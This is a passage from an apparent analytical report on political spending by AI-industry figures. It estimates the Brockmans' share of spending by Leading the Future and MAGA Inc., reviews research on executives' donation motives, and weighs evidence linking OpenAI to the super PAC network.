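All these totals measure what donors put in. A candidate under attack may care more about what a super PAC spent and whose money it was. A method called proportional look-through can estimate this, even though the gifts are pooled. It assumes that a donor who supplied a third of a committee's income paid for a third of everything it bought:

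donor's share of spending = (donor's gifts ÷ committee's total receipts) × committee's spending

In early December, Citation Needed put the Leading the Future network's receipts at $80.8 million and its independent expenditures at $37.6 million. Citation Needed appears to have counted $5 million of the receipts twice. NOTUS, a news outlet, reported that Think Big had received $5.5 million by the end of 2025, with $500,000 from an outside donor and the rest from Leading the Future. Without the double count, the network raised about $75.8 million. The Brockmans gave $25 million, or 33 percent of that, so their share of the spending is about $12.4 million. (With the double count, it would be $11.6 million.) The $12.4 million figure is close to Transformer's $12.6 million only by coincidence.

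The method also works for a single race. The network spent $8.2 million against Bores, and the couple's share of that is about $2.7 million.

The calculation gives a very different result for MAGA Inc. The committee began the year with $304.4 million, took in another $170.3 million and spent $471.2 million, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed on December 3. It spent more than $170 million in the last three weeks of the campaign, according to Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*. The Brockmans gave in 2025, so their gift has to be compared with all the money available in 2026, assuming the committee spent none of the gift before January. They supplied 5.3 percent of the $474.7 million available, so their share of the spending is $24.8 million, nearly the whole gift.

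The two results add up to about $37 million, but the MAGA Inc. figure covers everything the committee paid for, while the Leading the Future figure covers only independent expenditures. The latter therefore leaves out overhead and the $5 million that the super PAC gave to Build American AI.

### What look-through assumes

The method treats every dollar in the pool as interchangeable, so a donor's share depends on what other people give. By the end of 2025, the Brockmans had supplied half of Leading the Future's money. In February 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz together gave another $25 million, and the Brockmans' share fell to a third although their gift had not changed.

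Conditions on a gift complicate the total further. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had supplied $20 million of it, and the CNBC article put the group's spending at $20 million. Look-through would assign a quarter of that spending, $5 million, to Anthropic. If some of the spending went on elections, the formula would attribute a share of it to Anthropic even though the company had forbidden that use. The ban's real effect depends on whether Anthropic's money freed other donors' money for elections, which the formula cannot show.

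Late reports can also distort the result. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) covers a committee that Leading the Future's network set up late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. By December 1 the committee had spent $2.51 million, all of it on Darline Graham's Senate race, but its latest available figure for receipts, as of September 30, was zero. The calculation above includes that spending and assumes that the network's usual donors funded it in their usual proportions.

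Look-through probably understates the influence of early donors. Leading the Future might never have started or attracted other money without the Brockmans' first gifts. Look-through also leaves out money a committee has not spent, though a large reserve may be enough to worry a legislator. The $12.4 million is the Brockmans' share, and attributing it to OpenAI would still require evidence that the couple were acting for the company.

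### Matching the figure to the question

To find out whether OpenAI spent its own money, a reader can start with the total of zero and then ask the company about gifts to nonprofits. Employer matching works better for questions about the workforce, such as which candidates OpenAI's researchers support, as long as one $12.5 million gift does not dominate the total. The $25 million total is the best figure for what OpenAI's president and his wife have spent on the fight over AI regulation.

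White's $50 million measures more broadly how much the company's leadership may have done to win favour with an administration that has tried to block state AI laws. OpenSecrets' rule is useful for comparing many companies or industries consistently because researchers don't have to guess each donor's motives. But if Bores wants to know how much of the advertising against him the Brockmans paid for, the best available estimate is the $2.7 million from look-through.

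## Research on whether executives' donations serve their companies

Economists and political scientists have studied the donation records of hundreds of thousands of executives and directors. Their results suggest that most of the giving is based on the donors' own politics and a smaller part on their companies' interests. The Center for Political Accountability's *Corporate Political Activity Primer* (2026) notes that outsiders nevertheless often see a senior executive's personal gifts as a reflection of the company.

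### Giving as consumption and giving as investment

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) argue in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that a political donation is a form of consumption, much like a gift to a charity or a public radio station. In their account, people give because they hold strong views, because an election excites them or because a friend asks. Rhodes, Schaffner and La Raja (2016) call this the dominant explanation in political science in *Financial Capacity and Strategic Investors in an Era of Deregulation*.

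In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics when government policy is worth enormous sums to them. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that $192,000 of contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 secured more than $5 billion of benefits over five years. If donations paid that well, they argue, every industry would rush to make them, yet 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and few PAC gifts came near the legal limit. They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's side.

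They also looked at executives, but only 94 of them, from 12 large corporations. In the 1997–98 election cycle these executives gave an average of $7,500 each, including $3,000 to their own companies' PACs. That was about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that went to political campaigns in 2000, so by this measure top executives gave about the same share of their income as the country as a whole.

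The rival account treats a donation as an investment, made in the expectation of a better policy or a hearing from a legislator. An executive can benefit through the company, since a helpful law raises profits, which in turn raise the value of the executive's bonus and shares. Sanford Gordon, Catherine Hafer and Dimitri Landa tested this link in 2007 with 1,144 executives. According to the summary in Bonica's *Avenues of influence* (2016), they found that executives gave more when their pay was more sensitive to the company's performance.

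The two accounts predict different choices. A donor who gives out of conviction should stick with one party, care about close races and give more as income rises. Such a donor should care little whether a politician sits on the banking or agriculture committee. A donor who gives as an investment should prefer likely winners and powerful incumbents, keep on good terms with both parties, and move money when power changes hands.

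### Most executives back their own side

Bonica tested these predictions on the 4,493 people who were chief executives or directors of Fortune 500 companies in July 2012. More than 83 percent of them had made political donations, totaling $852 million since 1979. Of those who gave to a presidential nominee in 2012, only 3 percent gave to both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Of the 951 who had given only to Obama in 2008, just 19 gave only to Romney four years later.

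Company PACs gave 65 percent of their money to Republicans in 2005–06, when Republicans controlled Congress, and split it about evenly after Democrats took over. The executives and directors instead gave more to their preferred party when it was out of power. The Republican share of their money rose from 48 percent in 2005–06 to 61 percent in 2008 and 91 percent in 2010, when many of them made large gifts to outside groups trying to win back the majority.

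Bonica then compared two statistical models for each donor who had made at least 25 federal contributions between 2004 and 2012. One model predicted gifts from how close the donor's political position was to the candidate's. The other used features that would attract an investor, such as incumbency, membership of the majority party and the chance of winning. The ideological model fitted clearly better for 397 executives and directors, and the investor model for only 27. Among company PACs, the ideological model fitted clearly better for 111 and the investor model for 680. Neither model fitted clearly better for another 366 executives and directors, so the test was conclusive for only about half of them.

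An obvious objection is that an executive who always backed the party that favoured his industry would look ideological in this test, even if his reasons were commercial. Bonica replies that directors of the same company often support opposing politicians. If they were giving to serve the company's interests, they should choose similar candidates, unless they disagreed about what the company needs. This is fairly persuasive about directors as a group. But he adds that a divided board can benefit the company by giving it friends in both parties, so a donation can help a company even when the donor didn't intend it to.

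### When belief and interest point the same way

We can't learn much from divided boards about a single executive whose beliefs happen to suit the company. Someone who runs an oil company probably thinks that oil is good for the country and that environmental rules go too far. Either conviction or calculation could lead that person to donate to a politician who agrees, so we can't tell the motive from the donation alone. Researchers call this an identification problem.

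Data on party preference alone don't show whether executives donate out of personal belief or to serve their companies. Cohen and colleagues, in *The Politics of CEOs* (2019), studied 5,078 chief executives of S&P 1500 companies and, according to Teso (2022), in *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, found a substantial preference for Republicans. The executives may have liked Republican ideas, or expected lower taxes for their companies, or both. A larger sample would not help separate these motives, but a situation in which the company's interest changes while the donor's beliefs stay the same would.

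*Campaign Contributions over CEOs' Careers* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2013) covered all 1,556 people who became chief executives of S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2008. It compared each person's political donations while chief executive with the same person's donations at other times. Being chief executive raised a person's donations by $4,029 per two-year election cycle, or 137 percent.

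A working paper by Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2012) illustrates the pattern with a union leader. Michael McNally, an air traffic controller, had never made a campaign contribution before he became president of his union in 1997. He then gave regularly for three years and stopped when he returned to his old job. Among the chief executives, higher pay explained only part of the increase in giving, and giving rose as much among outside hires as among those promoted from within. The split of their donations between the parties hardly changed. It seems that the job affected how much they gave, while their own politics still decided which party received it.

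The extra money may not have served the company. A new chief executive gets more invitations to fundraisers and may simply enjoy spending time with senators. Fremeth and colleagues concede that some of the increase could be an agency problem, in which managers follow their own preferences at the expense of their duties.

**Committee seats.** A design that comes closer to the company's interest is the one in Teso (2025), in *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites’ Campaign Contribution Behavior*, which covers 401,557 executives and directors of 14,807 companies between 1999 and 2018. Edoardo Teso, an economist, asked what happens when a member of Congress joins a committee that matters to the donor's company. He worked out which committees mattered from the three issues on which each industry spent most in lobbying. His 2022 version sets out the equation:

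y(i,j,t) = α(i,j) + δ(j,t) + ξ(i,t) + β·C(i,j,t) + ε(i,j,t)

Here y is 1 if executive i gave to politician j in election cycle t, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the politician then sat on a committee relevant to i's company, and 0 otherwise. β, the main quantity of interest, is the change in the chance of a gift when the politician gains or loses a relevant seat. The terms α, δ and ξ control for other explanations. α covers any lasting reason why this executive likes this politician, such as shared ideology or friendship. δ covers whatever made the politician attractive to all donors in that cycle, and ξ covers whatever made the executive unusually generous that cycle. ε is the unexplained variation.

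Without these controls, executives were 84 percent more likely to give to politicians on relevant committees than to others. With the controls, the difference fell to 11 percent. So only about an eighth of the raw gap can be attributed to seeking influence, and someone who looked only at who gave to whom would have greatly overestimated that motive.

The 11 percent could still reflect executives' personal interests. A politician who joins the energy committee may be showing an interest in energy, which would appeal to energy executives who care about the subject. Teso tested this by comparing majority and minority party members. A committee seat should be an equally good sign of interest for both groups, but majority members have more power over legislation. Executives were 20 percent more likely to give to majority members on relevant committees, and the effect for minority members was zero.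 Giving also changed abruptly when a politician joined or left a committee, with no trend beforehand.

Teso estimates that without the influence motive, executives would have given about $20 million less, a modest 5.8 percent of what they gave to members of relevant committees. This is a minimum, because politicians can also help a company in ways the estimate doesn't cover, such as voting on a bill that never came through their committee. The $20 million is also more than half of the $37.6 million that the same companies' PACs gave to members of Congress. Part of the answer to Tullock's puzzle may be that counting only PAC money leaves out some of what companies' leaders spend on influence.

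Richter and Werner (2013), in *Campaign Contributions from Corporate Executives in Lieu of Political Action Committees*, found that executives gave more to candidates for Congress when those candidates refused money from company PACs. Between 1991 and 2008, 51 candidates refused it in at least one election, and most of them accepted it in others. The increase in executives' giving was about as large as an average PAC's gift to an average candidate, which suggests that executives were filling in for their PACs. If they gave purely from conviction, a candidate's policy on PACs should have made no difference, and if they took the refusal as a sign of hostility to business, they should have given less.

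Some politicians may have expected executives to give personally in place of their company's PAC. Teso repeats a PAC officer's account of John Kerry, who publicly refused PAC contributions. According to the officer, Kerry's staff still called the corporation to say he expected $5,000 in personal contributions from its executives.

The study compared candidates who accepted PAC money with those who did not, rather than companies with and without PACs, so it doesn't show whether executives at a company without a PAC, such as OpenAI, donate as a substitute for one.

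**Comparison with ordinary donors.** The newest of these studies, *Mixing Motives*, uses donations up to 2024 and argues that the two accounts are compatible. It classes some gifts as strategic, such as those to influential members of Congress or to candidates of both parties for the same chamber in one election cycle. In a given cycle, about 1 percent of ordinary donors to House candidates give to both parties, compared with 20 percent of chief executives at large listed companies.

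The paper's supplementary appendix pairs 10,584 executives with ordinary donors who gave in the same election cycles and had donated in almost the same way before the executives were promoted. Before the promotions, both groups made about 2.5 percent of their gifts strategically. Afterward, the executives' share rose by about 6 percentage points relative to that of the paired donors. For chief executives it rose by 10 or 11 points, and for those at the larger listed companies by 19 or 20.

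This finding conflicts with Bonica's less than it seems to. He found that executives rarely back both opponents in a single race, whereas *Mixing Motives* counts giving to a Republican in one race and a Democrat in another as support for both parties. Under a slightly stricter definition, strategic gifts made up less than a fifth of the average large-company chief executive's giving, and most of the rest could well be personal.

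### Who follows whom inside a company

When an executive and a company support the same politicians, it can be hard to tell who is following whom. In a later draft comparing executives' gifts with those of their companies' PACs, Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele found that each followed the other. Executives gave to the candidates their PAC supported, especially those important to the company. But PACs also gave to candidates the executives supported who had no particular importance to the company.

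*Corporate Political Donations* lays out a view that fits that second pattern: managers may use a company's political budget as a perk for themselves, because they have political preferences and the company has none. On this view, shareholders can't easily see this happening, and it may hurt the company's returns.

Employees also tend to give to the politicians their chief executive supports. In federal elections, they give about three times more money to those candidates than to others, after adjustments for the company, the candidate and the election. They may be following the chief executive's lead, but they may also have reached the same view independently, since a law that threatens the company also threatens their jobs.

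An executive's gift that matches the company's lobbying is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the gift serves the company. The executive may be supporting the company's policy, or may have shaped that policy to fit convictions he already held. In the second case, the gift would be personal in origin even though the company now shares his politics.

### Signs that a gift serves the company

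The studies suggest signs to look for in the public record that an executive's donations serve the company. None of these signs is proof, and each has an innocent explanation that needs checking.

Timing is the easiest to check. In the committee study, gifts changed when a politician's power over the company changed. Teso also found that executives were at least 9.7 percent more likely to give to members of Congress, and gave at least 17.1 percent more money, in cycles when their company was lobbying the federal government. A researcher can compare the date of a gift in FEC records with the company's quarterly lobbying reports. But a big fight over regulation also motivates people with sincere opinions about it, so a gift made during one could reflect either the company's interests or the executive's own views.

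The recipient's power over the company is better evidence of motive, especially if the donor has little else in common with the recipient. A conservative executive's gift to a liberal committee chair who oversees his industry is hard to explain as self-expression, unlike his gift to a conservative challenger in a close race. A super PAC holds no office, so a researcher studying gifts to one would have to look at the legislators it supports or attacks and what they can do to the company.

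A break from past giving can also be revealing because partisan habits are so stable. The useful comparison is with the donor's record before he took the job, including which party he supported and how much he gave. But newly rich people often start giving more to all sorts of causes. Fremeth and colleagues were able to adjust for chief executives' pay. Adjusting for wealth is harder with a founder whose fortune and company grew together, because he may never have had the money without the company.

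Pay tied to the company's value is the longest-studied sign that an executive's donations serve the company, though the evidence for it is perhaps the weakest. Gordon and his co-authors observed executives only while they were in office, between 1996 and 2002. Fremeth and colleagues point out that this shows pay and giving were correlated, but can't show how becoming a leader changed anyone's behaviour. The appendix to *Mixing Motives* has the same weakness. Executives whose pay depended more on performance generally made a larger share of their gifts strategically, but the link was mostly not statistically significant when the researchers compared each executive only with himself at other times. Some of the results also disappeared under stricter definitions of a strategic gift.

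Owning a large stake is of little use for identifying which founders donate on their company's behalf, because nearly all founders own one. A founder who donates to protect the value of his shares is looking after his own wealth. His donations may help the company, but that doesn't make him its agent.

Another sign that an executive's donation serves the company is that it goes where the company's own money can't. Executives in Richter and Werner's study seem to have given this way when candidates refused money from their companies' PACs. The sign is strongest when the executive starts giving just as the company loses its own way to give, and weakest when the company never gave that way.

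### From capped gifts to eight-figure ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from small gifts to candidates. The law caps such gifts, and in Teso's data the median was $1,000. He left out donations to outside groups, and the chief-executive and PAC-refusal studies cover years only through 2008, before super PACs existed. Greg Brockman himself gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, more than 800 times the $15,115 that the average sitting chief executive in the 2012 working paper gave per cycle.

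Gifts of that size weaken one of the main arguments for the consumption account. Ansolabehere and colleagues based their reasoning partly on how little people give. The average individual contribution in 2000 was $115, too little for a donor to expect it to buy a law. An executive who gave the usual 0.05 percent of his annual pay would have to earn $25 billion a year to give $12.5 million. But a billionaire can spend millions on a cause he cares about without noticing the loss, so the size of the gift doesn't establish an investment motive.

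The evidence on larger sums is limited and mixed. The surge of giving to outside groups in 2010 was strongly partisan, which fits the consumption account. But Teso found that executives gave more strategically before *Citizens United* than after it. He suggests that executives have less reason to give their own money strategically when their companies can spend on elections directly. If so, executives might have more reason to do so when their company refuses to spend its treasury money on elections. Nobody has yet tested this with super PAC donations.

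In *Mixing Motives*, the clearest sign of strategic giving is donating to both parties, but this sign is also hard to apply to AI donations. Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties, but someone who sincerely cared about AI policy and little else might do the same.

The samples also consist mostly of large companies, many of them publicly traded, whose hired managers answer to boards and shareholders. Companies controlled by one person may behave differently. Oxbow, Contran and Crow Holdings spent more on independent expenditures in 2012 than any other corporations. Bonica notes that all three were private and that each was controlled by a major Republican donor who had also given millions personally. He thinks divided boards may keep other companies from partisan spending, a restraint that doesn't apply to an owner with no one to persuade. In companies like these, the distinction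 between the owner's politics and the company's may matter little.

Trackers that match donors by employer would also miss people who don't list the company when they donate. Teso describes a director of the bank Comerica and of Central Garden & Pet who made nine donations and named neither company as his employer in any of them. Teso found the donations only because he had the man's full career history.

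These studies measure averages over thousands of people. Teso estimates that the influence motive accounts for about $6 of every $100 that executives gave to politicians on relevant committees. Even if the true figure were several times higher, an executive's gift to such a politician would, without other evidence, probably have been made for some other reason. Attributing a particular gift to a company requires evidence about that donor.

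## OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

Outsiders know more about Greg Brockman's reasons for giving than about most executives'. He has discussed them in interviews and in messages to OpenAI's staff, and people inside both the company and the super PAC network have talked to reporters. This evidence is partly on the record and partly anonymous, and much of what else is said about his reasons is inference.

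### From the launch to the missed payment

Leading the Future announced its launch in the last week of August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* that it would put $100 million behind AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Two political consultants, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, run the group. Vlasto has worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and is a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm.

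Some of the first coverage attributed the money to OpenAI itself. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) listed the company among the "heavy hitters" behind the $100 million. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez's request for comment.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) dates the Brockmans' gifts to September 12, 2025, three weeks after Andreessen Horowitz's first. The group said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. According to Stan, it told the New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but the money had not arrived by then. The pledge has misled some reporters. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that the couple had put $50 million into the group that year, when they had given $25 million, all of it in 2025.

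OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future, an unnamed employee told Transformer. On May 28, Build American AI, the nonprofit in the super PAC's network, criticised part of an Illinois AI bill. The same day, Brockman denied that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future and said the money was his and his wife's, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

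Lovely reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed the company's statement to employees on June 1. OpenAI published it that day. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at the company, was pleased that staff could now show it to people who work in Congress.

Ten days later, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public on September 30, when the New York Times reported it.

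Yildirim quotes another line from the message: "I've been thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it." If Brockman meant changing Leading the Future's direction, he thought he could do so, which would be more influence than OpenAI or the super PAC has acknowledged. He may only have meant repairing the damage to OpenAI.

The network still had money to spend without the missing $25 million. Leading the Future ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and the whole network reported $34 million in cash in late October, according to Bot Mutiny.

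### What ties the group to OpenAI

Brockman has significant power at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) described him as the executive in charge of its infrastructure programme, to which the company had committed about $1.4 trillion. In August 2026 he called the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Leading the Future campaigns against candidates who want to restrict data centres, so his donation helped to protect the programme he runs at OpenAI.

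This overlap is documented, but it doesn't show whether Brockman gave on his own behalf or OpenAI's, since he may sincerely believe that the world needs more data centres.

Brockman's explanation can support treating the donations as OpenAI's position or as his own. He told Wired that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. Attack of the Fanboy, which also summarised the interview, reported that he tied the donations to OpenAI's broader mission. That sounds more like an executive than a private citizen. But OpenAI describes its mission as building AI that benefits all of humanity, and Brockman can also hold that goal personally.

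Before 2025, Brockman's largest political donation was $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. His gift to Leading the Future was more than 2,300 times as large. Research on executives suggests that such a break from past giving can be a sign that an executive is donating on the company's behalf, but there are other explanations here. AI was hardly an election issue in 2016, so a donor who cared only about AI would have had little reason to give. The couple are also now worth almost $30 billion, according to a Vanity Fair profile that the Ukrainian site Internetua summarised. Their $25 million was less than a tenth of one percent of that.

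Half of the $25 million came from Anna Brockman. Unnamed people in the technology industry told Vanity Fair that she takes part in decisions about OpenAI's work as well as decisions at home. If they are right, her gift is more closely connected to the company than it appears. But their account is anonymous and doesn't suggest that she gave on OpenAI's behalf.

Lehane's advice to Leading the Future is stronger evidence than Brockman's cheque, because Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs and his job includes influencing the policies the network campaigns on. A company spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year". Transformer reported that he was one of a group of people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its two partisan super PACs and Build American AI.

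Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. But the claim is still hearsay, and press offices often leave questions unanswered for reasons unrelated to whether a claim is true.

Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and that he was no longer involved with the group. He was a well-known political consultant long before he joined OpenAI, so a colleague might well have asked him for private advice. If he was acting for OpenAI at the start, that would not make the company responsible for every later decision, but it would make it hard to describe Leading the Future as something OpenAI's president did on his own.

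The most direct evidence still comes from texts by Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. He named OpenAI as one of his project's four funders and wrote that the project's corporate funders had a say. He was speaking under his own name about his own budget. But Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that neither the organisation nor any of its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with" Build American AI.

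Leamer may have been listing Leading the Future's backers and using "OpenAI" to mean Brockman, as journalists do. He also wrote that Leading the Future "funds my crew", which would explain why he thought of its donors as his own.

The super PAC's records complicate that explanation. According to Transformer, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025. But Leading the Future's report shows spending of only $11 million that year, $10 million of which went to its two partisan super PACs. NOTUS reported a $5 million gift to Build American AI, but that exceeds the remaining spending, and the report lists just $500,000 under "other disbursements", where such a gift would normally appear.

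So unless the $10 million was a budget that the groups never fully spent, or paid for later, most of it must have come from unidentified donors who do not appear in the super PAC's records. This doesn't show that OpenAI was one of them, and two official spokespeople have said it was not. But Leamer's first text, about four separate funders, may not have been just a loose description of the super PAC's donors. Build American AI could settle the question by publishing the donors' names.

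In the spring of 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stricter one. Build American AI endorsed the stricter bill after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act while still spending millions against its co-author. Transformer noted that both groups had shifted towards OpenAI's position at about the same time. Andreessen Horowitz, their biggest known backer, had not obviously changed its position, since another group it supports had opposed both the stricter Illinois bill and the RAISE Act.

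This is suggestive, but it is all inference. OpenAI and the two groups faced the same angry public and the same newly passed laws, and each could have decided separately to stop fighting them. They also disagreed on an important detail, mandatory outside audits. Build American AI warned in May that such audits could become politicised or ineffective, but by September, according to Yildirim, OpenAI was backing two bills in Congress that would require them.

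### What separates the group from OpenAI

The financial records are the best evidence in OpenAI's favor because they support its claim that it gave the super PAC Leading the Future nothing. Citation Needed reports that the super PAC raised $75.1 million over the election cycle, and gifts from the Brockmans, Perplexity, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders account for the whole sum.

Andreessen Horowitz's first gift is listed under the firm's name as well as its founders', while the Brockmans' gifts are listed only under their own names. Critics can reply that a company with a billionaire president doesn't need to donate itself, but that would be equally true if Brockman had acted entirely alone, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was behind the gifts.

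Andreessen Horowitz's larger share of the funding is also a reason not to treat Leading the Future's positions as OpenAI's. If funders have a say, as Leamer wrote, the firm should have more say than the Brockmans, because it gave twice as much. The group has often taken positions like the firm's. Andreessen Horowitz has long argued against state AI laws, warning of a "patchwork", and the group's leaders used the same word at the launch. But a minority funder can still have influence, and the group's shift in the spring brought it closer to OpenAI than to its main backer.

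Other leaders at OpenAI didn't follow Brockman's example. The largest donations that Sam Altman, the chief executive, made in 2025 were $7,000 to a fundraising committee for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia, according to Gizmodo. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman's campaign. If OpenAI had asked its executives to support Leading the Future, more of them would probably have given, although a single gift of $25 million may have made more gifts unnecessary.

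OpenAI has also repudiated the group, and Lehane told the news service WP Intelligence that the company wasn't "so much into the tactics". In its June statement, OpenAI said that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the watchdog group the Midas Project had exposed. OpenAI's criticism suggests that it doesn't control the group, since companies don't usually draw attention to the bad habits of groups they control.

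But the repudiation came nine months after the launch, when staff were already in revolt and the group had had the Brockmans' money since September. It was also mostly about methods. Neither Lehane's remarks nor the statement criticised Leading the Future's goals, such as federal preemption or the defeat of particular candidates. OpenAI could answer that it had no reason to review the goals of a group it did not run. Still, people who had wondered for months whether OpenAI shared those goals did not find out.

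The staff's opposition is weaker evidence in OpenAI's favour than it first seems. Many people at the company disliked the super PAC, and some later pooled money for a rival one, but employees don't decide OpenAI's political positions. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan summarises, they also criticised Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. They were among the people best placed to judge whether OpenAI's leaders were behind the gift, though it is unclear whether they had inside knowledge or were guessing from public facts.

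Brockman's retreat can also be read both ways. He said that his donation had become a distraction for people at OpenAI, not that he had changed his mind about AI policy. It is considerate for a company's president to drop a private project because it embarrasses his colleagues. But his decision also shows that he weighed OpenAI's interests when deciding what to do with his own money, at least once the gift began to hurt the company. Outsiders can't tell whether he had done the same when he made the pledge.

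### The wording of the June statement

OpenAI wrote its statement carefully, and several of its denials are narrower than they sound.

| OpenAI's words | What they deny | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "We have not made donations to any super PACs" | Company money for Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs | Money for nonprofits such as Build American AI |
| "We also haven’t made any donations to political candidates or campaigns" | Direct company gifts to politicians | Advice, staff time and other help |
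| "any engagement with that organization has been in a personal capacity" | That the Brockmans acted for OpenAI | Lehane's advice, which the statement doesn't mention |
| "OpenAI does not direct the activities of LTF" | Control at the time of writing | Influence short of control, and the company's part in the launch |
| "or have visibility into their operations" | Inside knowledge on the company's part | What Brockman himself learned as a major donor |
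| "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" | Authority to speak for the company | Whether a group wants the same laws as OpenAI |

OpenAI's spokespeople later addressed part of the first gap by denying that the company had funded Build American AI. One also said that OpenAI had not provided "any support" to either group. That is hard to reconcile with Lehane's advice, unless OpenAI regards the advice as his own and not the company's.

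OpenAI's statement says employees may donate to political organisations or advise them in their personal capacities, and that they then speak only for themselves. That rule is sensible for an engineer who volunteers on a campaign, but it works less well for Lehane, whom OpenAI pays to influence AI policy. If he can advise an AI super PAC privately, outsiders cannot tell that advice from his work, because the subject and the skills are the same. OpenAI did not mention him, though it could have explained when he advised the super PAC, how much advice he gave and whether his colleagues knew.

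"Visibility" raises a similar problem, because a company knows things only through its people, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the super PAC's biggest donors. He said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, according to the Wall Street Journal. He might have learned of those decisions from public FEC reports, so the remark doesn't contradict OpenAI's denial. But the denial would still be true if the group briefed him regularly and he told nobody at work.

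OpenAI also asks people to judge its policy views by what it says and does "publicly". That is fair for lobbying and endorsements, but as a general test it would leave out most of the evidence in this case, because Lehane's consultations and Leamer's texts became known only through reporters' work.

No public record contradicts the statement's denials, and companies have ordinary legal reasons to choose their words narrowly. The boldest sentence, about outside groups, commits the company to the least in future. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI was backing the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that will work with local politicians to prevent bans on data centres. OpenAI can support such a group and still maintain that the group doesn't speak for the company, though a local official who deals with the group will probably assume that it does.

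### The gifts to MAGA Inc.

The Brockmans' $25 million for MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, is harder to classify. It equaled their gifts to Leading the Future and arrived on the same day, September 12, 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*. The timing suggests that the couple planned the donations together, but it doesn't show why. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) counted the gift among three that made up more than half of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025.

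Leading the Future exists to influence AI policy, so OpenAI has an interest in what it does. MAGA Inc., by contrast, supports a president with policies on many issues, including immigration, trade and abortion. Many people give to it for reasons unrelated to their employers, so it would be a mistake to read the donation as OpenAI's position on border enforcement.

According to Internetua's summary of the Vanity Fair profile, Brockman has described himself and his wife as donors who care about a single issue, AI. His record fits that description better than it fits ordinary partisanship. Bonica found that executives seldom switch parties, but Brockman gave to Clinton's campaign and later to Trump's super PAC.

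If AI was the reason, the gift could have been a reward for policies Brockman liked, a way to gain access, or both. The Decoder notes that OpenAI stood to gain from the administration's plans to loosen regulation and replace state rules with federal ones, and that large donors may hope for access. The Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, says more broadly that many of MAGA Inc.'s donors stand to benefit from Trump's policies. In October 2026, the Brockmans attended a private dinner with the president at Mar-a-Lago.

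That is evidence of motive and opportunity, but similar evidence would exist for any rich person in the AI industry who gave to Trump. The administration's policies also don't all serve OpenAI's interests, since its attempts to cut green energy production could slow the construction of the company's data centres.

The MAGA Inc. donation lacks the kind of evidence that makes it a serious question whether Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI. No reporter has found that Lehane or anyone else at OpenAI advised on the gift, no one at MAGA Inc. has called OpenAI a funder, and the super PAC's positions have not followed the company's. OpenAI did not mention MAGA Inc. in June, and the only thing it said then that covers the donation was its general rule about employees' private politics. On this evidence, the gift shows something about how OpenAI's president tries to influence AI policy, but treating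 it as the company's endorsement of Trump would require much more evidence.

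## Anthropic's restricted gifts, its company PAC and employee donations

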